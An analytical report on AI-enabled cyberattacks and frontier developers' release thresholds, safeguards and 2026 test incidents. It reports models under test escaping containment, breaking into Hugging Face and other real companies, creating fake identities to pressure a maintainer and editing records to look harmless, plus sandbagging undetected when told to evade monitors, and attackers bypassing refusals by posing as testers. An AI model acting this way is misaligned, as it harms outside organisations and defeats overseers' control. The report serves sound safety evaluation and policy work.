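The best-known case is the Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which AI did most of the tactical work. Anthropic said the attackers had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. They got past Claude's refusals by posing as security testers and dividing the operation into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude's results sometimes included passwords that did not work or public information presented as secret, so the attackers had to check them.

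Some outside security researchers doubted the account because Anthropic had published no technical evidence, such as network addresses or samples of malicious code, that others could use to check it. Anthropic knew more than anyone else because it had the logs, but it was also describing its own product. Its figure of 80–90%, even if accurate, describes how the attackers divided the work between people and Claude. A well-staffed state team might have broken into the same few organisations without Claude, though more slowly or with more people. The case is good evidence that attackers can use a model for most stages of an operation, but it is little help in estimating how much harm the model added.

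Later cases suggest that attackers have moved on to harder tasks. According to Expert Insights, Google has disrupted the first campaign to use a zero-day exploit developed by AI. If so, attackers are now using AI for work that only experts could do before. Investigators can rarely be sure from the exploit alone that AI developed it, because a person can edit a model's code or imitate its style.

By late 2026, governments were attributing serious incidents to AI. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) lists recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The British target was the Department for Work and Pensions, where some online services were unavailable for days. "AI-assisted" can describe anything from a well-written phishing email to an agent that runs the whole attack, so the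 label alone does not show that these attacks used the abilities that Zero Energy measures.

The NCSC also received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. But victims may have become more likely to report an attack, or to suspect AI, after the news about the Department for Work and Pensions. Criminals may also have switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway. If a gang that made 20 successful attacks a year with its old tools makes 20 a year with a model instead, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises from 0 to 20 while the harm stays the same.

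Counting all attacks avoids having to decide which ones involved AI. The NCSC's annual report counts 1,831 reported attacks between September 2025 and August 2026. Of these, 337 needed the centre's support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. But the period ended just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so these figures are only a baseline for judging the model's effect.

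In the same report, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote-access service. All four are ways of getting in, a stage that the router error let the models largely skip. A model's success inside Zero Energy is therefore most informative about what an intruder could do after getting in.

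Developers' logs are currently the best source on how attackers use a model, because they record the requests themselves. But each developer's logs cover only its own users, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model leaves no such record. If open-weight models catch up with Astra in 2027, investigators will increasingly have to infer AI's role from what they find on victims' computers. Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require organisations in essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. That should make counts of attacks more complete, although a rise after the law takes effect could be partly due to the new duty to report.

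### What would justify a claim about harm

Suppose someone claims that a new model has caused more ransomware attacks on small hospitals. A range test could show that the model can carry out the step that used to stop the gangs, provided the range resembles a hospital's network and includes whatever defenders hospitals have. The gangs might still be unable to use that ability. A trial could show whether people with a typical gang's skills do better with the model, safeguards included, than with the tools they already use.

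Those two results would still only be a prediction of harm. To show that harm has occurred, investigators would need logs or forensic evidence that the model did that step in actual hospital attacks. They would also need to show that the total number of successful attacks, or the losses from them, rose more than it would have without the model. They could estimate this by comparing hospitals that had already fixed the relevant weakness with similar ones that had not. If attacks rose equally in both groups, the model's help with that weakness probably did not cause the rise.

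For the Astra models, the published evidence covers the first part of this chain reasonably well and the rest poorly. It supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, without its safeguards, could probably take over some unmonitored real networks once it has a way in. The rise in reported attacks is consistent with growing harm from AI in general, but it does not show how much any one model contributed. The NCSC's advice to patch faster applies whatever that contribution was, because fast patching also stops attackers who use no AI.

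## Thresholds, safeguards and release decisions by developers

Evidence of harm from real attacks arrives only after a model is in use, so developers must base release decisions on tests and forecasts. By late 2025, twelve companies had published policies for making these decisions. If a model reaches a defined capability level, the company promises to take certain measures before releasing it or, at the most dangerous levels, before developing it further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists other features that many of the policies share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests and a procedure for changing the policy.

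A company can apply its safeguards once tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, or as soon as it cannot rule this out. If assessors think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, waiting for proof means doing nothing, while acting on doubt means restricting a model that is probably below it. Unnecessary restrictions cost money and delay useful work, but a missed danger could give criminals a powerful attack tool, so acting on doubt makes sense when the possible harm is severe. It also allows for the possibility that testers failed to elicit the model's full capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

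The Frontier Model Forum describes four kinds of threshold. Compute thresholds are based on the computing power used in training. They are easy to measure, but more computing power does not always mean more danger. Risk thresholds directly limit the likelihood or severity of harm, but these are very hard to estimate. Outcome thresholds describe a specific attack and how much the model contributes to it. Most companies use the fourth kind, capability thresholds. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk and a better guide to danger than computing power. The US government also has a capability threshold, which is classified.

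### Four companies' cyber thresholds

The table shows four companies' cyber thresholds as the Forum listed them. The Forum did not name the company that uses the term "cyber uplift level 1", but it is Google DeepMind's.

| Company | Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" |
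| OpenAI | Critical | develops working zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
| Anthropic | Cyber operations | can "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | gives enough help with high-impact attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
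| Meta | Cyber 1 | breaks into a company-sized network that follows best practice, from start to finish, without human help |
| Meta | Cyber 2 | finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them |
| Meta | Cyber 3 | causes widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams |

The same test result can count differently under each policy. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy range in all twelve runs, which is good evidence that it can attack "reasonably hardened" targets, as OpenAI's High level requires. The result falls short of Meta's Cyber 1, which gives "fully patched" as an example of best practice, because the range's software was at least ten weeks out of date and the models effectively started inside the network. No range result could show whether a model has reached Google DeepMind's level, because that level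 depends on expected harm in the world.

OpenAI requires itself to have safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model. Before large-scale internal use of one, it must also have safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself. For a Critical model, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without its recommendation. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. In the 2025 versions of their policies, Anthropic left the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, Google DeepMind to internal governance bodies,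 and Meta to a leadership team. All of these people work for companies that earn money from releases.

The quality of the advice also depends on the staff who prepare it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites an August report in the Financial Times that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### How OpenAI came to name Astra Critical

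In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High. This was a precaution, as OpenAI had not established that the model had reached that level. OpenAI later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High too.

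On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, improved protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

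Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The threshold was one reason for these delays, but OpenAI also used the pause to secure its training systems after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. Astra was not involved in that incident.

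OpenAI then built a new test set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed V8 flaws, because Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was hard to interpret. The flaws in ExploitBench were public, and the model might have seen them in training. On the new set, Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered two zero-days and used them in an attack. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to full control.

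On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model. The evidence shows exceptional ability but does not fully match the threshold, which requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems. The expert assessments that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also paraphrased "without human intervention" as "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker condition because a person could still choose the target and correct mistakes. Astra solved none of Irregular's "Elite" challenges. OpenAI therefore seems to have been cautious in its classification, which is reasonable because no company could test a model on many critical systems in a few weeks.

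OpenAI released Astra two days later with its strongest cyber functions restricted. A small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and other defenders were to get this access later through the Daybreak Blue programme. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk get a version that refuses a wider range of requests. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

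Whether OpenAI followed its own rule on halting is debatable. Its 2025 framework gives detailed examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August OpenAI was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls.

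OpenAI can reply that until 1 September it had only failed to rule out the Critical level. It can also point out that its announcement that day said safeguards for a Critical model must "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model for serious attacks, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. But OpenAI gave no minimum score for either requirement, so outsiders cannot check whether Astra met them.

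### Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview

Five months earlier, Anthropic had limited access to a whole model, Mythos Preview, to selected organisations. The results on The Last Ones and ExploitBench support Anthropic's description of the model's abilities.

But these tests only partly match Anthropic's cyber threshold. The threshold's examples include "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains" and network intrusions that are hard to detect, whereas ExploitBench uses known flaws and The Last Ones has no defenders who could detect an intrusion. The threshold also has only one level, unlike OpenAI's, so Anthropic had to judge separately who should get the model and on what terms.

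Because Anthropic restricted the whole model, it did not have to rely on refusals to prevent misuse by millions of unknown users. It still had to trust a limited number of organisations, including to keep intruders out of their accounts. Nobody else could use the model, whether for ordinary work unrelated to security or for tasks such as a small company checking the software it writes for rural hospitals.

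OpenAI's approach spread Astra's general benefits much more widely, but it depends on safeguards that can distinguish defenders' requests from attackers'. Both approaches give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. That advantage may not last long, because UK AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to six months behind.

### The risk that remains after safeguards

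A more capable model can pose less risk than a weaker one if its safeguards are much better. In the invented hospital example, a model that attackers could use freely added $20 million a year to expected harm. Safeguards that prevented nine-tenths of this would leave $2 million. Developers also have to protect the model's weights, because thieves who copied them could run the model without the safeguards, and the full $20 million could return.

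Under its framework, OpenAI assesses the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report. Staff list the ways in which a release could cause severe harm, match each with safeguards, and report how well those safeguards work. They then estimate what risk is left. OpenAI can argue that a safeguarded model is safe from malicious users on three grounds:

- **Robustness:** users cannot get the harmful help because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks.
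- **Usage monitoring:** detectors or staff stop a user before the harm becomes unacceptable.
- **Trust-based access:** the people who get access will not misuse the model.

Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview relied heavily on trust, while the public version of Astra relies mainly on robustness and monitoring.

Developers cannot test safeguards just by repeating capability tests with the safeguards switched on. The model would score low because it refuses, but the score would not measure how much effort an attacker needs to get past the refusals. OpenAI has abandoned this practice as "flawed" and suggests measuring the effort directly. Other useful measures include how quickly the developer fixes a newly discovered jailbreak and how many accounts a tester can open without being caught.

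An example with invented numbers shows why accounts matter. Suppose each jailbreak attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that the model withstands n attempts is then:

**(1 − 0.01)ⁿ**

If each attempt to bypass a safeguard independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If monitoring also has a 5% chance of closing the account after each attempt, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding with that account falls to about 17%. With ten accounts, it rises to 84%. Good monitoring therefore achieves little if banned users can easily come back. Layers of protection also help less when one trick defeats several of them, such as a request that looks harmless to both the model and the detector.

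OpenAI tested Astra in a similar way. Automated attackers adjusted their approach over several turns, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Half the prompts in a fixed jailbreak set came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to create training data, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to resist familiar attacks. OpenAI ran these tests without the detectors that protect the public product, so ordinary users face additional barriers. But automated attackers may miss methods that a patient human would find.

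### The Government Accountability Office tests

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, covertly tested the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. GAO released the results on 18 November. MeriTalk (2026) reports that investigators randomly assigned two of the products to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack with explosives and two to one about economic harm from an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards on all four products responded, for example by refusing requests or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them and obtained usable information from each product in less than 12 hours of testing.

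MeriTalk does not specify whether the grid scenario involved a cyberattack. People can attack a grid without computers, as in 2013, when someone damaged transformers at a California substation with rifle fire. The results are therefore evidence that people could bypass these safeguards, but not that the products help anyone hack a power company.

Anthropic pointed out that the tests captured one point in time, had too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between products, and GAO agreed. The small sample makes it hard to estimate how often bypasses succeed or which product is safest, but it matters much less for GAO's main finding, because one success proves that a bypass was possible.

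OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused many requests or given safer answers, and it asked GAO to clarify where details in the plans had come from. The request was fair because the investigators had combined the products' answers with other sources and their own experience. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and said ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. To measure uplift, GAO would have needed a second group of investigators who made plans without AI. Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, also described their work to strengthen safeguards. All the tests took place before Astra's release, so they do not show how well its safeguards work.

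### Risk from internal use

Developers often use their best models internally for weeks or months before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives the example of Mythos Preview, which was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public announcement. During such a period, an employee could misuse the model, an intruder could steal it, or the model could attack other systems without being asked, and limits on customers' access would not prevent any of these.

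A company can easily leave gaps in its monitoring, as OpenAI's account of its own shows. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concentrated on the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. The extra computing power required is roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

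The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detection. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent might therefore continue for about an hour after detection. That may be soon enough to stop a long intrusion, since GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, but it may be too late to prevent an agent from copying out a password or a small file.

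Monitoring also depends partly on a model's written reasoning, which is becoming less useful for this purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected as well. These results do not show that Astra evades monitoring without being told to.

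By November OpenAI had introduced safety reviews at several points before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, and a model needs a review to move from one to the next: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to customers. The company considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. It also said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

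According to Maheshwari and colleagues, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all now require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report their safeguards. The researchers propose that whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it should write a new report arguing why that use is safe.

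### Vague and movable thresholds

Critics argue that the policies leave too much to a company's discretion. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

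Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. Many wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, and often did not make clear who made the final decision or held a veto. Some policies had also become weaker over time without a clear explanation.

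The scoring criteria follow an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the study, so a company with a different view of good risk management would score lower. The researchers assessed what companies had promised, not whether they kept their promises or how well the measures worked. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

Some policies allow developers to lower their standards in response to competitors. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Even with these conditions, if several companies had similar clauses, each could move a little closer to the least careful among them. Stelling and colleagues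 warn that comparisons with competitors could weaken standards collectively.

The companies' levels are also hard to compare. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft's High level includes models that meaningfully help a low-to-medium-skilled attacker by discovering new zero-day exploit chains. OpenAI classes the development of zero-day exploits in many hardened systems as Critical. Similar findings might therefore lead one company to announce "High" and another "Critical". The Michael Dukakis Institute objects that OpenAI sets both the scale and the "Critical" threshold, and also decides when a model has reached it.

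Developers partly accept these criticisms. The Forum, which speaks for them, acknowledges that "significant" uplift has no agreed definition and that companies have to use judgement. There is also a good argument for some discretion. If a company had defined its threshold in 2025 as a score on Cybench, a model could have reached it by cheating or using leaked solutions, and would have looked as dangerous as one that could solve the tasks itself. OpenAI therefore sets indicative scores in advance but combines them with expert judgement.

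This argument supports flexibility about the tests, but it is not a reason for a company to omit who decides, how long a review takes or what would make it stop. The law may even encourage vagueness. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, according to Stelling and colleagues, and a company is less likely to violate a vague promise.

### Warnings as marketing

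Alarming findings can also serve as advertising. Customers could take Anthropic's warning that Mythos Preview was "far ahead" in cybersecurity as a recommendation. Limited access may make a model more attractive too, because organisations with access get something their competitors cannot buy.

OpenAI said it announced its doubts about Astra because the public and security specialists should know about a possible change in capabilities. Its actions partly support this explanation. The company says its new security standards were very costly and delayed its research, and the Dukakis Institute, although critical of the company's control over the scale, credits it with disclosing facts against its own interest. OpenAI may still have had a commercial motive, since a company can profit from a sincere warning.

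A developer's motive for making a claim matters less when outsiders can test it. UK AISI, for example, confirmed that Mythos Preview and Astra were unusually capable. Outsiders can less easily check how well safeguards work in daily use, because the developer has the logs and knows how many attacks its monitors missed. A developer also has more to gain from exaggerating its safeguards than from exaggerating the danger, because it must show that the safeguards are sufficient before releasing the model.

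## Unrequested attacks by models under test

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' computers while assessors were testing the models. Developers design most of their safeguards to stop people from misusing a model, but nobody had told these models to attack those organisations.

### Propensity, capability and misuse

Misuse begins with a person who wants to cause harm, such as a criminal who tells a model to break into a hospital's network. Capability is what the model can do, and propensity is how often it takes harmful actions that nobody asked for.

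Propensity is harder to judge in a cyber test because the testers tell the model to attack something. An attack counts as unrequested if it targets systems the testers did not mean to include. If they never told the model where the boundary was, crossing it is weaker evidence of a harmful tendency. A model may also follow the rules on easy tasks but break them when it cannot succeed any other way, so a rate of unrequested attacks means little without a description of the test conditions.

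Early cyber assessments measured what a criminal could get out of a model, not the model's propensity to attack unasked. Testers told the model to attack and counted the flags it found. They also had little reason to worry about unrequested attacks. In December 2025 a British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, stated that no model in UK AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

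A tendency to launch unrequested attacks becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. If a company gives its agents 100,000 tasks a month and one task in 10,000 leads to an unrequested attack, it should expect ten attacks a month. A strong model would break into some of its targets, while a weak one would fail all ten times.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the benchmark of exploit tasks, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it did not intend to release. The agents were supposed to have no direct internet access and could get software packages only through an internal service. OpenAI reports that from 8 July agents used a previously unknown flaw in that service to get online, where they looked for material to help them solve the test. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, might have the solutions. Between 11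 and 13 July they took control of parts of its production systems with the help of login credentials they had found on the public internet. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In May an agent whose task was accidentally impossible tried to reach the internet through the same package service, and by 26 May other agents had succeeded. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test run did not need to stop. By then agents had administrator control of the service, and on 4 July their activity made it fail. OpenAI took the service offline, added restrictions and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

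After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents from that review, all in environments run by Anthropic's evaluation partner Irregular. In each, a Claude model was asked to find a flag in a fictional scenario and told that it had no internet access, although it did.

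Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name, and took credentials and data from it. Claude Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before the registry removed it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that company to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

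Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar break-in by one of its models in Irregular's environment and said Irregular had reported related incidents involving other developers.

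UK AISI's incident happened in the last week of July, while the institute was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. According to AISI, agents took 19 unrequested actions on the live internet in 10 of these runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people install. It proposed a harmful change to a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

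| Assessor | Conditions | What happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internet access blocked; safeguards reduced | Agents got around the block and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity six days after the breach ended |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | Models told they had no internet access, but they had it; misuse detectors off | Four models broke into real systems in seven runs | Anthropic searched old transcripts |
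| Irregular, testing OpenAI models | Models told they had no internet access, but they had it; safeguards reduced | A model broke into a real website that shared a name with its fictional target | Irregular notified OpenAI |
| UK AISI | Internet access allowed on purpose; misuse detectors off | 19 unrequested actions in 10 of 122 runs | Security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system |

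*OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports another case, from September, in which an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian health service's statistics portal and opened files that were not public.

### Failed containment and deliberate internet access

The OpenAI and Irregular cases were containment failures, because the developers believed the models could not reach the internet. UK AISI did not try to keep its models offline, because it wanted them to be able to download tools, as a human attacker would. The same kind of behaviour in its tests was therefore not a containment failure.

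OpenAI's case is the strongest evidence of capability, since its models defeated a barrier meant to contain them. It is also good evidence of propensity. The network's controls blocked one agent's attempt to get online, which was a clear sign that it was crossing a boundary, and the agent then found another way. However, the agent's purpose was narrow. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the breach, concluded that it "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The research model had also gone through training in the weeks when agents could get online through the package service, and may have learned then that such routes work.

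In this test, one shared service was too weak a barrier. Many agents used the same login and could leave each other messages there. OpenAI's staff also treated the early signs as technical faults to repair and kept testing the models that had caused them.

The models did not have to break out of Irregular's environment to reach the internet. Their instructions were false, and the cases are mainly evidence of how a model reacts to signs that its instructions are false. The failure in the test was basic. Anthropic acknowledges that neither company knew the test machines were online, and that checking every route to the internet beforehand could have revealed it. An unnamed source gave Axios a somewhat different account, saying that the environment had internet access for realism and that the companies had not fully agreed on how to run such tests. If that is right, this was partly a failure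 of communication between a developer and its contractor.

UK AISI's case provides the weakest evidence about escaping containment and the strongest about deception. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and some they could not, but gave no rules for using the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond its task. AISI thinks this pushed models towards breaking rules, but some agents did so even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. The lack of internet rules also does little to excuse inventing people to mislead a volunteer, since few human testers would need a rule against it.

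The rates differ widely between incidents. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in. In UK AISI's test, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included unrequested actions, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models. AISI's figures come from one difficult task, while Anthropic's combines several models and many kinds of task, most of which may have given a model no reason to look for a target online.

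The difference between Mythos 5 and the other models in AISI's test is also less certain than the counts suggest. Statistical formulas usually assume that runs are independent, but one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another developer's agent had left in public. Some of the ten runs may therefore have gone wrong only because an earlier one had.

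### What the models took to be real

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. The models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that they believed this. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model had decided to stop.

It later revised both judgements. Its researchers restarted the recorded runs from chosen points and changed the evidence to see whether the model acted differently. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw a single piece of the evidence, without the history of the run, were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system.

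The research model continued its attack in most of the restarted runs, so it may have stopped in the original run by chance. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. This fits the experiments better than the first explanation, that the model was sincerely mistaken about its surroundings. A sincere mistake should disappear as the evidence improves, but Mythos 5's error mostly persisted.

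The same results show that a few incidents can establish little about a model's limits. Anthropic reports that in its four cases Claude never tried to hide its actions and never coordinated with other agents. But in UK AISI's test, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity after someone challenged it, and agents shared accounts with one another.

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents. In one, a puzzle with no solution inside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet. However, Mythos 5 had wrongly stated the same thing before its real attack.

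### UK AISI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI also turned its incident into a test and ran it on GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. The test had no internet connection, and AISI switched off the detectors that would normally block such behaviour. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model received a summary of failed attempts at its task. The model then proposed an attack on software outside the test's scope, created false identities and made harmless contributions to win the trust of a simulated reviewer.

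According to Help Net Security, Astra carried such an attack through to the end in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. These figures do not measure propensity alone, because a model has to be able to finish the attack as well as willing to start it:

**P(completed attack) = P(the model attempts it) × P(it succeeds, given an attempt)**

Suppose two models are equally likely to attempt the attack, each doing so in 40% of runs. If one succeeds in 73% of its attempts and the other in 16%, the first will complete the attack in about 29% of runs and the second in about 6%. The gap between Astra and Sol could therefore come partly from Astra's greater skill. Skill is probably not the only cause, since AISI found that Astra also carried out unrequested attack activities more often overall than the two older models.

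Unclear instructions explain some of the behaviour. AISI rewrote them to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, after which Astra completed such attacks only occasionally. Astra also often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval, even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated. A company whose agents receive similar automatic replies could have the same problem.

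OpenAI reached an apparently opposite conclusion in Astra's system card, which describes the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Gooding reports that Astra triggered 34 serious warnings in the company's simulation of 54,218 tasks, while Sol triggered 73. In one of Astra's cases, it extracted a password-like credential and used it to read private messages.

Both findings can be correct. OpenAI based its simulation on its own staff's coding tasks, whereas UK AISI gave the models a difficult attack to carry out and told them what had already failed. Astra may therefore be safer than Sol in everyday work but more dangerous when given a difficult attack. OpenAI's figures are more relevant to a company that uses the model for programming, and AISI's to one that uses it to test its own defences.

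AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its result. If Astra noticed that the developers and software were simulated, it may have attacked more freely because nobody could get hurt, or less freely because it suspected someone was watching. The 29.2% could therefore be too high or too low for the real internet, and repeating the simulation would not show which. Another limitation is that AISI modelled the test on an attack it had already seen. It acknowledges that finding new kinds of failure remains an open problem.

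### What assessors changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review first found signs of internet access. UK AISI stopped the related tests within an hour of its alert on 28 July and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. Irregular paused the evaluations involved in OpenAI's case.

In August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced three lasting changes. Testers must now justify internet access for each cyber evaluation instead of granting it by default. Monitoring will track each run in real time and be able to block actions, because the July alert came from a general security system that detected the traffic afterwards. AISI is also redesigning its tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task, and adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. On 1 October it published an update on the changes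 made so far and the remaining work. According to Mathur, AISI kept the internet off for Zero Energy.

Developers are extending similar requirements to their contractors. Anthropic now sets conditions that outside partners must meet before they can run an unreleased model without its cyber safeguards. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with partners on test scope, isolation, credential handling, monitoring, stopping conditions, and who must be told about an incident. Irregular is writing a white paper on containment. These are still separate commitments, and none of them is a common standard that an outsider could check an assessor against.

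The incidents suggest that such a standard should require assessors to try to reach the internet from inside the test machine before every series of runs, because instructions and configuration files can both be wrong. Agents should not share logins or storage, because sharing them would let a discovery in one run spread to the others. Fictional companies need names that no real organisation uses. Someone must have the authority and the duty to stop a run, since OpenAI's staff saw the alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

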